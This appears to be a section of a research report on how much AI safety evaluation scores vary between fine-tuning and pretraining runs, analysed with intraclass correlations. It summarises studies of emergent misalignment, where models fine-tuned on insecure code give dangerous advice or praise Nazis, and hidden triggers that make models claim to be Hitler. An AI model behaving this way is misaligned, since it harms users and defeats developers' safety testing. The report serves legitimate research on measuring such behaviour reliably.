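Sampling more responses to each item reduces only the variation within items. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, calculated how much this can help. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with two prompt templates and five attempts per template, mostly at temperature 0.3. An automatic checker marked the programs, so there was no judge model to add noise. For one model with *N* problems and *R* attempts at each,

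variance of the score = [*V*(item) + *V*(residual)/*R*] / *N*

Going from one attempt to an unlimited number therefore divides the variance by at most 1 + *V*(residual)/*V*(item). This ceiling equals 1/ICC when the problems are the groups, as in Mustahsan and colleagues' analysis. Its median across models was 1.34, so unlimited attempts would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the typical model, and by 23% for the model that would benefit most. The gain is small because the models passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of problems. The ceiling would be higher at a higher temperature or with more problems of medium difficulty.

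Two or three attempts per problem are still worthwhile, because one attempt isn't enough to separate the two variances. Beyond that, the best number depends on costs. Zhou and colleagues find that a second attempt becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a response. Well-tested programming problems and carefully written safety scenarios easily cost that much.

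The ceiling applies only if the claim extends beyond the benchmark's own items, a distinction that Knopov and Shvai also draw. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency, distinguishes generalised accuracy, which covers new problems, from benchmark accuracy, which covers only the test's own items. Item sampling counts as error only for generalised accuracy, so *V*(item) drops out of the formula for benchmark accuracy, and enough repetition can reduce the remaining variance to almost nothing. Treating all 495 attempts in Zhou and colleagues' data as independent is wrong for both purposes. It made the interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for the 99 problems in the test.

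Repetition is much more useful when two models answer the same questions, because the difficulty they share cancels out. Wang finds that sampling noise usually exceeds question noise in such comparisons. One of them compared two training methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The standard error from questions was a sixth of the standard error from sampling, so unlimited repetition would have cut the total standard error by more than 80%.

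More sampling makes a claim about the recipe only slightly more precise. In the five-run example, unlimited sampling would lower the standard deviation of a run's score from 3.5 points to 3.4.

### A design that separates the sources

Neither Larsen, Messing, Zhou and colleagues nor *When No Benchmark Exists* trained any recipe twice, so their data cannot be used to estimate an ICC for training runs. The differences between models in these studies combine the effects of the lab, the recipe and the training run.

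To isolate training noise, a team needs several runs of one recipe, at least two responses from every run to each of the same prompts, and a second judge on some of the responses. Two runs are the minimum, although even five give an imprecise estimate. With five runs, 440 prompts and two responses to each, the team collects 4,400 responses, which usually takes little compute compared with the training. It then computes three mean squares. The last column uses the variances assumed at the start of this section.

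| Mean square | What it estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | *V*(residual) + 2*V*(run × item) + 880*V*(run) | 1.039 |
| Run × item | *V*(residual) + 2*V*(run × item) | 0.071 |
| Residual | *V*(residual) | 0.035 |

Subtracting each row from the one above separates the components. *V*(run) is (1.039 − 0.071)/880, or 0.0011, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.3 points between runs. *V*(run × item) is (0.071 − 0.035)/2, or 0.018. If the team had only one response per prompt, the last two rows would merge, but it could still estimate *V*(run).

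The residual still includes the judge's inconsistency, which the team can measure by having the judge label some responses twice. For yes-or-no labels, the judge's noise variance is half the rate at which the two labels disagree. In Larsen's data, the judge gave different labels to identical Qwen 2.5 responses in 3.6% of pairs, which implies a variance of at most 0.018, or half of the residual in the example. For Llama, the rate was 0.4%, so the judge's noise would add little to the residual.

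A second judge lets the team check whether the differences between runs depend on which judge labels the responses. The team compares the gap between the two judges' averages from run to run. If the judges disagree on 11% of responses, as Larsen's did, a subset of 200 responses per run gives each gap a standard error of about 2 points. This is precise enough to detect a strong bias towards one run, but not a slight one.

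Zhu and colleagues suggest rotating several judges through the items, which doesn't require collecting more labels. On MT-Bench, with five labels per question, a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of trials, compared with 20% for rotated judges. In a retraining study, the same judge should label a given item in every run, so that the judge's strictness cancels out when the runs are compared.

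The team should also decide how to treat variation between checkpoints within a run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages each run's score over its last few checkpoints before calculating the standard deviation between seeds, which removes short-term fluctuations and helps to locate the source of the noise. A developer who releases a single checkpoint should leave the fluctuations in, because they affect the released model. The paper also proposes the spread among the final checkpoints of one run as a measure of noise that takes little compute, but this spread cannot include differences between runs.

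The same subtraction can separate stages of training. *GSLM2* (2026) does this for a speech system with two stages, an encoder that converts audio into units and a language model trained on those units. The paper trained the language model eight times with the same seed and the same encoder. Subtracting the residual variance among these runs from the variance observed across encoders gives an estimate of the encoder's contribution, which was between 67% and 98% of the training variance, depending on the metric. The calculation assumes that the effects of the two stages add together. A safety team could apply this method to pretraining and fine-tuning, but would have to fine-tune several separately pretrained models.

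## How far safety scores move between fine-tuning runs

Fine-tuning takes far less compute to repeat than pretraining, so most of the direct evidence on how much safety scores depend on the run comes from fine-tuning. In the studies so far, large effects usually keep their direction when the seed changes, but differences of a few points often don't. A few behaviours appear in some runs but not in others trained the same way.

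Most of these studies use LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

The gap between 0.73 and 0.82 on SORRY-Bench comes from a larger experiment. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two sets of harmless instructions, Dolly and Alpaca. Each set had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They trained every combination with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes through the data). In all four combinations, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more of the 440 unsafe requests than the base model, so for these models the conclusion that fine-tuning lowers safety held when the seed changed.

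The nine-point gap overstates the usual variation because it is the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch. Five draws from a normal distribution span 2.3 standard deviations on average, but the widest of 20 such spans would be about 4 standard deviations. Epochs of the same run resemble each other, so the effective number of spans may be closer to four, and the widest of four would be about 3.2 standard deviations. If runs vary equally in every combination, a nine-point gap implies a standard deviation of roughly 2.2 to 2.8 points, including some sampling noise. The five-run example in earlier sections had a standard deviation of 3.5 points because it was built around the extreme gap. Even with the smaller standard deviations, two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by about 3 points.

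Smaller differences are less reliable. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at temperature 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped heavily. Fraser and colleagues warn that a team with only one fine-tuned model might have reached a different conclusion. The risk is smaller if the team tests the same model at both temperatures, because the result then varies only with sampling noise of about a point and any real difference in how models respond to temperature. A paper needs to report the within-model difference for each seed to show how often it would change sign, because overlapping ranges can't show this.

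Another comparison in the same paper was much clearer. When the team fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, again with five seeds, it ended up far less harmful than when they used the human-written Dolly answers or the original Alpaca answers. This suggests that the increase in harmfulness comes mostly from the new content and not from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

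Results from five seeds apply only to the models and recipes that the team repeated, so more Llama runs would not have revealed the exception that Fraser and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini. They fine-tuned it on Alpaca with five seeds through OpenAI's commercial service, and the resulting models were safer on average than the base model, although their scores varied widely. The team suspects that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after fine-tuning.

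A later paper from the same Canadian research group, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found more exceptions. It fine-tuned four models on five datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmarks. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. Only Llama-3.2-1B ended up more harmful on average. As noted earlier, fine-tuning seemed to raise or lower the safety of a larger Llama model depending on the benchmark.

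The choice of judge could also reverse a trend. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, the share of responses that the Llama Guard classifier called harmful fell between the first and fifth epochs, while the share that SORRY-Bench's own judge counted as compliance rose. Fraser and colleagues had used the SORRY-Bench judge, so their result for this model matches the rise. A Qwen model fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions answered many safety prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Retraining wouldn't expose this error if every run learned to answer in single letters. The bands in the paper's charts show variation across four LoRA settings, so they don't measure variation between seeds.

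Seed variation also depends on the metric. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with three safety recipes, using two seeds for each, and compared the seeds at up to 12 epochs. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 percentage points for the rate of unsafe responses to harmful prompts and 8 points for over-refusal on XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses safe prompts that look dangerous. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so 8 points is about 20 prompts, and part of that gap may be evaluation noise. Rates near zero also have less room to vary, which makes the unsafe-response rate look stable.

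Composite scores can magnify the variation. The two identical runs in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* had the same harm score after an attack, but their resilience scores were 72 and 81. The resilience score combines the change in harm with the refusal rate, so it picks up noise from both the pre-attack harm score and a refusal rate based on ten prompts.

### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

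Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow task. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to programming.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, using seeds 100 and 200. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 the best aligned. The effect is the score after secure code minus the score after insecure code. It was significant with both seeds in two models, with only one seed in three, and with neither in six. The twelfth model had no result for the second seed.

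| Model | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 | Significant with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | Seed 200 only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | Seed 200 only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | Seed 200 only |

Schreiber and Goldstein do not calculate an ICC for these effects, but the one-way formula can be applied to their five published pairs. The base models are the groups and the two seeds are the members of each group. The mean square between models is 2.79 and the mean square within them is 0.44, so

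ICC = (2.79 − 0.44) / (2.79 + 0.44) = 0.73

About 73% of the variance lies between models. The remaining 27% combines the effect of the seed with evaluation noise. A high ICC is reassuring here, because it means that one seed gives a fair idea of which base models are most susceptible. (The paper does report an ICC of 0.98, but that one describes how consistently the judge scored the same completions.)

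The ICC estimate of 0.73 is very imprecise, with an exact 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.97. It also depends heavily on DeepSeek-V3.1, whose average effect is twice as large as any other model's. Without DeepSeek-V3.1, the ICC is 0.22.

All five models had a significant effect with at least one seed, and choosing models by their results can distort the ICC in either direction. The paper's appendix gives the effects with both seeds for 11 models. Using all 11 raises the ICC to 0.84 (interval 0.52 to 0.95), partly because several of the added models had effects close to zero with both seeds. The larger set is a better basis for a general claim, and its ICC depends less on DeepSeek-V3.1, since removing that model lowers it only to 0.72.

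The second seed, 200, gave the larger effect in all five pairs and in 8 of the 11 models. Its effects were 0.47 points higher on average across all 11, a shift that chance would produce about 3% of the time. Seed 200 may have put the training examples in an order that encouraged misalignment in many models, or the evaluation may have differed between the two rounds. Two seeds are too few to tell these explanations apart.

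The one-way formula counts this shared shift as disagreement within models. Treating the seeds as crossed with the models, as in ICC(3,1), removes the shift and raises the coefficient to 0.93 for the five models and 0.89 for the 11. These higher figures are suited to comparing which models are more susceptible. The one-way figures are more relevant to the size of the effect in any one model, because a developer who fine-tunes once doesn't know whether the seed will be mild or severe.

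### Significant with one seed only

Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect "inconsistent" in the three models where only one seed gave a significant result. That label describes two separate tests, each comparing one seed's effect with zero. Determining whether the seeds differ from each other requires a test of the difference between the two effects.

For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was 0.99 with the first seed (*p* = 0.051) and 2.06 with the second (*p* < 0.001). The first *p*-value implies a standard error of about 0.51. If the second effect has the same standard error, the difference of 1.07 has a standard error of 0.72 and a *p*-value of about 0.14. The same calculation gives *p*-values of about 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and 0.07 for Qwen3-30B-Base. None of the three models shows a clear difference between seeds.

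Two tests often disagree about whether an effect exists, even when nothing changes between runs. If a model has a stable effect and each test has a 50% chance of detecting it, two tests will both detect it a quarter of the time and disagree half the time. A count of models with "consistent" effects therefore depends on the number of prompts as well as on the models, because more prompts make each test more likely to detect an effect.

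Evaluation noise could account for most of the disagreement in these data. The published *p*-values allow a rough estimate of the noise for nine of the 11 models. On average, noise alone would produce a within-model variance of about 0.30, and the observed variance was 0.24. The seed could still have an effect, because the published tests probably overstate the noise in a comparison between seeds. Every model completed the same sentences, and the one-way formula overstates the noise for the same reason when runs share prompts.

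The clearest sign of a seed effect is in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had an effect of 0.33 with one seed and −0.37 with the other. The difference has a *p*-value of about 0.005, which is borderline after allowing for 11 comparisons. The paper lists this model as having no emergent misalignment because neither seed produced a significant harmful effect, so the classification doesn't reflect the change of sign.

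Seeds also affected the paper's proposed remedy, which is to stop training before misalignment appears. For each run, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the latest checkpoint at which the model trained on insecure code was not significantly worse than its control. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who used the first run's stopping point for the second would have stopped too late by the paper's criterion. Stopping at step 12 in the second run kept only 75% of what the model had learned about the coding task, compared with 97% at step 24 in the first. Developers therefore need to check the stopping point in each run. It also depends on sample size, because fewer differences would be significant in a smaller evaluation, so later checkpoints would count as safe.

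Some effects are large enough that these problems matter less. When the same team trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly more misaligned. This effect is much stronger than the insecure-code result, but it is weaker evidence of broad misalignment because the advice overlaps with the benchmark's questions about harm.

### Data and training settings

Results also conflict on whether larger models are more susceptible to emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein averaged the effect over seeds in 13 models, including GPT-4o, and found a correlation of 0.67 with model size. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship with size. It used only one fine-tuning seed for each of the 104 combinations of model and dataset, and it acknowledges that its error bars leave out variation between fine-tuning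 runs.

The disagreement probably comes more from differences in the models and datasets than from the use of a single seed. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends on models with more than 200 billion parameters. If the ICC of 0.84 is about right, using one seed instead of the average of two would lower a correlation of 0.67 only to about 0.64. A single run is still weak evidence about any one of the 104 combinations.

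Small changes to the training data may matter more than the seed. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately. After the team removed a superficial difference in the data without changing its meaning, the models again cycled between misalignment and realignment. The team concluded that the effect may partly reflect quirks of the datasets and evaluations. Repeating the same fine-tuning with new seeds cannot test for this, because every run uses the same data.

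In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) changed the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. They searched for pairs of runs in which one model was better aligned than the other despite having learned the training data at least as well. The largest such gap in alignment shrank steadily as they evaluated more responses, as expected if it came mostly from sampling noise. In most of their experiments, models with a lower training loss (a closer fit to the training data) were more misaligned. A team that repeats a recipe should therefore record each run's final loss, since runs may differ in safety simply because some learned the task better than others.

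### Behaviour that appears in only some runs

Fine-tuning runs can score almost the same on data like their training set and still behave very differently on other data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The training data evidently did not determine how the model would handle these pairs, so the results varied between runs. Fine-tuning on cooking recipes or code probably doesn't determine safety behaviour either, so stable accuracy on the training task is weak evidence that safety is stable.

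*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in a safety experiment. The dataset, from Betley's follow-up work on hidden triggers, mixes about 3,000 harmless examples with 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography. The 90 questions share an unusual format, and GPT-4.1 models trained on this dataset often claim to be Hitler when a prompt uses that format. To prevent this, the team added to every training example an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. This technique, called inoculation prompting, gives the model an innocent explanation for the odd answers.

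Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with inoculation, each with a different seed, and asked each for its name 1,000 times in the unusual format. With no system prompt, four of the ten never claimed to be Hitler, and three others did so in at most 1% of responses. The rate without inoculation was 31%. The researchers count inoculation as successful in nine of the ten runs, but one failure in ten is compatible with a true failure rate of 0.3% to 45%.

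They then excluded the failed run from the rest of the analysis, which makes sense because they next asked whether successful inoculation leaves hidden triggers behind. But the later averages describe the recipes only when inoculation works, so a developer deciding whether to use inoculation would also need to count the failures.

The remaining models differed sharply on some triggers. With the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of responses. If the rate were 0% in half the runs and 90% in the other half, the response-level ICC would be 0.82, compared with 0.0047 in the five-run example. A thousand responses from one model would then provide about as much information about the recipe as one independent response.

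The wording of the inoculation prompt also mattered. With a different prompt, all the runs suppressed the persona, and it returned only when the system prompt closely resembled the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues therefore present the two prompts as examples of what can happen and caution against generalizing from them.

Their other experiments mostly average three to eight runs per condition and give bootstrapped intervals. In one, GPT-4o's misalignment on certain questions seemed to peak at an intermediate share of insecure code in the training data and then decline. Since noise could produce this pattern, they trained six models instead of three at the 20%, 50% and 90% shares, and the intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. It is sensible to spend a limited budget on extra runs where a surprising claim depends on them. The intervals are probably still somewhat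 too narrow, because a bootstrap over six runs underestimates the variance between runs by a sixth, and because the team examined several questions before finding the pattern.

### Cognitive biases

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured how much 32 cognitive biases varied with the fine-tuning seed. One such bias is the tendency to prefer a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three seeds each. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. On average, the bias scores had a slightly larger standard deviation across seeds than scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge.

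That comparison is hard to interpret because bias scores run from −1 to 1 and accuracy from 0 to 1, so the same standard deviation is a smaller fraction of the range for a bias score. Both figures also include evaluation noise. Estimating variance components for each bias would show which biases depend on the seed.

Averaging over the three seeds recovered part of each model's pattern. The averages correlated at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5 with the scores of the original fine-tuned versions, which used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. These correlations leave most of the variation among biases unexplained, although Itzhak and colleagues regard them as strong. The small number of seeds and the change of training method may both have lowered the agreement.

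They also fine-tuned each model on the other's instruction dataset, again with three seeds for each combination, and checked whether the resulting models were more alike when they shared a base model or a dataset. They measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are better separated. The score was 0.104 when models were grouped by base model, 0.028 when grouped by dataset, and 0.014 when grouped at random. The base model mattered more than the instruction data, although even 0.104 indicates heavily overlapping groups. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral from other developers showed the same pattern.

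Itzhak and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, but OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, and each comes from a single pretraining run. Repeating the fine-tuning three times cannot separate the effect of the pretraining data from the effect of the particular pretraining run.

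## How far safety scores move between pretraining runs

Researchers rarely repeat a pretraining run, because it takes far more compute than fine-tuning. For the 1-billion-parameter models that Chang and colleagues studied, one pretraining run took about 745 GPU-hours and the later safety training about 30. Chang and colleagues avoided most of this computation by using DataDecide, a public collection of models from the Allen Institute for AI. It includes three finished pretraining runs, with different seeds, for each of 25 datasets.

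The 25 recipes differ only in their pretraining data. Each of these 75 pretrained models received the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models. In this training, the model first learned to imitate example conversations, including refusals of harmful requests, and then learned to prefer the better of two answers. Each of the 150 models gave 20 responses to each of the 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and an automatic judge, WildGuard, labelled every response as a refusal or non-refusal. A model's failure rate is its share of non-refusals.

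### How often the models failed

The variance shares reported earlier (49% for the recipe, 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the seed of the safety training) are for average failure rates, corrected for the judge's errors. They convert directly into ICCs.

| Group | Calculation | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Models that share a recipe | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Models that share a pretraining run | 0.49 + 0.32 | 0.81 |
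| Models that share a pretraining run, once the recipe is fixed | 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.19) | 0.63 |

For a team that has already settled on a recipe, the relevant ICC is 0.63. Nearly two thirds of the variance between the team's models would come from the pretraining run, so repeating only the safety training would miss most of that variance. These are score-level ICCs, and with about 64,000 responses per model, sampling noise has a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points.

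A single model's failure rate has a standard deviation of 3.44 points around its recipe's average. The response-level ICC is about 0.0047, which happens to match the constructed five-run example. The usual formula for independent responses would give each model's score a standard error of about 0.2 points, which is 17 times too small for a claim about the recipe.

All three shares are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 12% to 70% for the recipe, 16% to 59% for the pretraining run and 11% to 37% for the seed of the safety training. Much of this uncertainty comes from a single dataset, which keeps only the 3% of documents that a filter for educational content scored highest. Models pretrained on it failed to refuse 66% of the time by WildGuard's labels, and the next highest recipe average was 58%. Leaving that dataset out of the published averages would lower the recipe's share from about half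 to roughly 28%, if the variance within recipes stayed the same.

The recipe's share also depends on the judge and the prompts. The table uses the judges' labels without the correction for errors, so its first row differs slightly from the figures above.

| Prompts and judge | Recipe | Pretraining run | Safety-training seed | ICC for the run, recipe fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, WildGuard | 51% | 31% | 18% | 0.63 |
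| Jailbreaks, Qwen3Guard | 23% | 49% | 28% | 0.64 |
| Plain harmful requests, WildGuard | 62% | 29% | 9% | 0.76 |
| Harmless requests, WildGuard | 12% | 72% | 16% | 0.82 |

The ICC with the recipe fixed, shown in the last column, varies much less than the recipe's share does. It does not depend on how different the 25 datasets happen to be, or on any judge error that affects a whole recipe equally. It is therefore safer to apply to another study, although it is also imprecise. For the first row, the exact interval for normal data, calculated from the published variance components, is about 0.45 to 0.76. At the lower end, the safety-training seed would matter slightly more than the pretraining run.

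Two of the researchers labelled a sample of responses by hand and confirmed only 53% of those that WildGuard had called non-refusals, although WildGuard missed very few real non-refusals. The correction for these errors assumes that WildGuard is equally unreliable for every recipe. The sample included only about 16 responses per recipe, too few to check this assumption, and the large drop in the recipe's share under Qwen3Guard is a reason to doubt it.

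### Comparing recipes with one model each

Single-model comparisons ranked two recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, with a 95% interval of 18% to 29%. The error rate was 45%, close to chance, when the recipes' averages differed by less than a point, and 0.6% when they differed by at least 8 points.

The variance components predict a similar rate. Recipe averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and single models have a standard deviation of 3.44 points around them. If both distributions are normal, the true difference between two recipes has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.5, and the error in the observed difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.44. The chance that the error reverses the order is

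(1/π) · arctan(3.44/3.5) ≈ 25%

The share of comparisons that come out backwards equals (1/π) · arccos(√ICC), where ICC is the intraclass correlation for models that share a recipe. At an ICC of 0.51, about one comparison in four comes out backwards. Even at an ICC of 0.9, about one in ten would.

The close match between 25% and 23.4% is partly luck. The unusual dataset inflates the spread of the recipe averages. Without it, the spread is about 2.1 points, and the formula gives a reversal rate of 32% for the other 24 recipes. A typical pair of these recipes is probably harder to rank than the 25% and 23.4% figures suggest.

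Using three pretraining runs per recipe, with one round of safety training each, lowers the standard error from 3.44 to 1.99 points and the predicted reversal rate from 25% to 16%. Repeating only the safety training, four times from the same pretrained model, lowers the standard error only to 2.93 points, because all four resulting models share that pretraining run's deviation from the recipe's average.

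### Which prompts the models failed on

Two models can have the same average failure rate and still fail on different prompts. The correlation between their prompt-by-prompt failure rates measures how much they tend to fail on the same ones. Twenty responses per prompt leave some sampling noise in these rates, which lowers the correlation. Chang and colleagues estimated the noise from the agreement between each model's odd-numbered and even-numbered responses and corrected for it.

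Models that shared a pretraining run correlated at 0.984 on average. The correlation was 0.811 for models that shared only a recipe and 0.779 for models with different recipes. (The similar figures near the start of this report are for a single recipe.) Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the recipe lowered it by another 0.032. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run.

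If we treat the correlations as ICCs, with each prompt as a group, they divide up the variance in a model's failure rates across prompts.

| Source | Average failure rate | Differences between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt difficulty common to all models | – | 78% |
| Recipe | 49% | 3% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 17% |
| Safety-training seed | 19% | 2% |

The recipe's share differs so much between the two columns because averages and correlations respond to different kinds of change. If a new dataset raises a model's failure rate by 5 points on every prompt, the average rises by 5 points, but the correlation with the old model stays at 1, because adding the same constant to every rate doesn't change a correlation. If a new pretraining run raises the rate by 15 points on half the prompts and lowers it by 15 on the rest, the average stays the same, but the correlation falls. In these models,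 changing the dataset acted more like the first case, and changing the run had both kinds of effect.

The figures for DCLM-Baseline, the dataset that Chang and colleagues used for their most detailed tests, show roughly how large the second kind of change is. A pretraining run shifted the failure rate on a typical prompt by about 14 points, up or down. If those shifts were independent, averaging them over 3,212 prompts would leave only 0.25 points. The run's actual effect on the average was about 2.7 points, so some runs were also more vulnerable in general. But an ICC on average scores misses almost all of the prompt-specific variation, because averaging cancels it out. To detect it, an analysis needs the failure rates for individual prompts and a run-by-item term.

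This variation matters to anyone who uses one model to find weaknesses in another. If a prompt got past one model at least nine times in ten, it did the same to 75% of models from the same pretraining run, 61% of models from another run of the same recipe and 59% of models with another recipe. Sampling noise around the nine-in-ten threshold explains some of the failures to carry over within a run. Only one comparison in about 240,000 involved a prompt that nearly always worked on one model and almost never on another from the same run.

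Rankings of prompt types were even less stable. Part of the benchmark grouped its prompts into 91 types. The type with the highest success rate was the same for 67% of pairs of models from the same pretraining run, but for 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe. When one type led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order was reversed 25% of the time on a model from another run of the recipe. A table of a model's weakest categories is therefore good evidence about that model but much weaker evidence about its training data.

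The pattern is distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for its closest match among the models trained with the other safety-training seed. The match came from the right run every time, and 98% of the time when they used just 50 randomly chosen prompts. The same method identified the recipe of a model from an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 cases, compared with two expected by chance.

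WildGuard's errors could have exaggerated the similarity within runs, because models from the same run often give nearly identical responses and the judge may make the same mistake on both. Two of the researchers checked this by hand-labelling 1,200 responses from four models. Without the correction for sampling noise, sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.156 under their labels and by 0.203 under WildGuard's. The effect is therefore real in these four models, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.036 to 0.294 under the human labels.

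### Changing the safety data

All of these comparisons keep the safety training fixed. Chang and colleagues also replaced the examples that teach refusal with other public safety data. Models from the same pretraining run, one trained on the old data and one on the new, correlated at only 0.558, compared with 0.811 for models that share just a recipe. Most of the drop came from one source of prompts, whose training examples were among those removed. Changing the safety data can therefore affect which prompts a model fails on more than a new pretraining run would.

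The replacement also cut the average failure rate for DCLM-Baseline from 49% to 25%. That drop is about seven times the standard deviation between models of one recipe, so comparing single models would almost certainly have detected it. Repeated pretraining runs matter most for detecting effects of a few points.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tests a smaller change. It continues one pretraining run for a final 500 million tokens, either with ordinary web text or with safety-related text. After identical later training with three seeds, the version with safety text kept more of its refusals on every benchmark. The two versions share almost all of their pretraining, so most of that run's peculiarities cancel out. But the three seeds repeat only the later training, so the better evidence that the result doesn't depend on one pretraining run is that the paper found an effect in the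 same direction in a second model, Pythia-1B.

### Why a seed does not reproduce a run

A DataDecide seed fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In the same-seed reruns described earlier, using the same seed raised the correlation between models from 0.814 to 0.844, only 18% of the way to the 0.985 correlation between models from a single run. On harmless requests, models from same-seed runs were slightly less alike than models from different-seed runs.

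Chang and colleagues started three short test runs from identical weights, with the same seed, code and settings, and found that most of the weights differed after one step. The differences were tiny at first but grew to about 2% of the size of the weights by step 100. At the end of a full rerun, the distance between its weights and the original run's was 94% of the distance between the original run and one with a different seed.

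The seed sets a model's starting weights and data order, and neither seems to matter by itself. Chang and colleagues also pretrained two models that each combined the starting weights of one run with the data order of another. Pairs that shared only their starting weights correlated at 0.822, as did pairs that shared only their data order. Pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823. Each figure is based on just two pairs of pretrained models, so there could still be small effects.

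Earlier work on neural networks found the same sensitivity. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) found that changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount a computer can represent produced nearly as much variation between finished models as all other sources of randomness combined. GPU rounding errors cause changes like this throughout training.

Repeating the seed works much better for safety training than for pretraining. Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training of 12 models from the same pretrained weights and with the same seed, but divided the work differently among the GPUs. The repeated models' failure patterns correlated with the originals' at 0.9999 after the noise correction, and their average failure rates differed by less than a point. Safety training probably diverges less because it is much shorter and makes small changes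 to weights that are already trained. A team that keeps the pretrained weights and records its safety-training seed can therefore come close to recreating a model.

### Small models from one family

All the models in this study have at most 1 billion parameters, and they share one architecture, one pretraining procedure and one method of safety training. Chang and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning that followed in the original procedure. The strongest current models are far larger and go through much more training after pretraining, which could reduce the influence of the pretraining run or add new sources of variation.

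Results from smaller models leave it unclear whether the effect of sharing a pretraining run grows or shrinks with model size. Sharing a run raised the correlation by 0.204 in models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The decline at 1 billion might continue. But the smaller models failed on most prompts, which leaves less room for their failure rates to vary, and the effect grew with size when Qwen3Guard was the judge. This test also used only one dataset, and some of the smaller models came from runs that continued past their planned length, which may have affected their learning rates.

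Larger models have been pretrained repeatedly, but without safety training. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes ten pretraining runs of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the seed for the starting weights. Each run took about 15,000 GPU-hours, according to Chang and colleagues. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs at each of five sizes and finds that language modelling is largely stable between them, with some exceptions. This is weak evidence that refusals are stable too, because Chang and colleagues' reruns ended with nearly the same loss on held-out text as the original runs but failed on noticeably different prompts.

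### Why the fine-tuning seed mattered more for BERT

The stage that matters is different in an older set of models, the 25 pretrained copies of BERT discussed earlier. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released them with *The MultiBERTs* to help researchers separate findings about one trained model from findings about the procedure that produced it. Knopov and Shvai calculated an ICC for the pretraining seed of 0.13 on RTE and 0.38 on both SST-2 (film reviews) and MNLI (sentence pairs), so the fine-tuning seed and any remaining noise account for between 62% and 87% of the variance.

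These figures can be compared with the 0.63 for jailbreaks because both are calculated from whole benchmark scores with the recipe held fixed. Some of the gap could be due to chance. The exact interval for an ICC of 0.38 in this design runs from about 0.20 to 0.59, which overlaps with the jailbreak interval of 0.45 to 0.76. The interval for RTE ends at 0.33, below the jailbreak interval.

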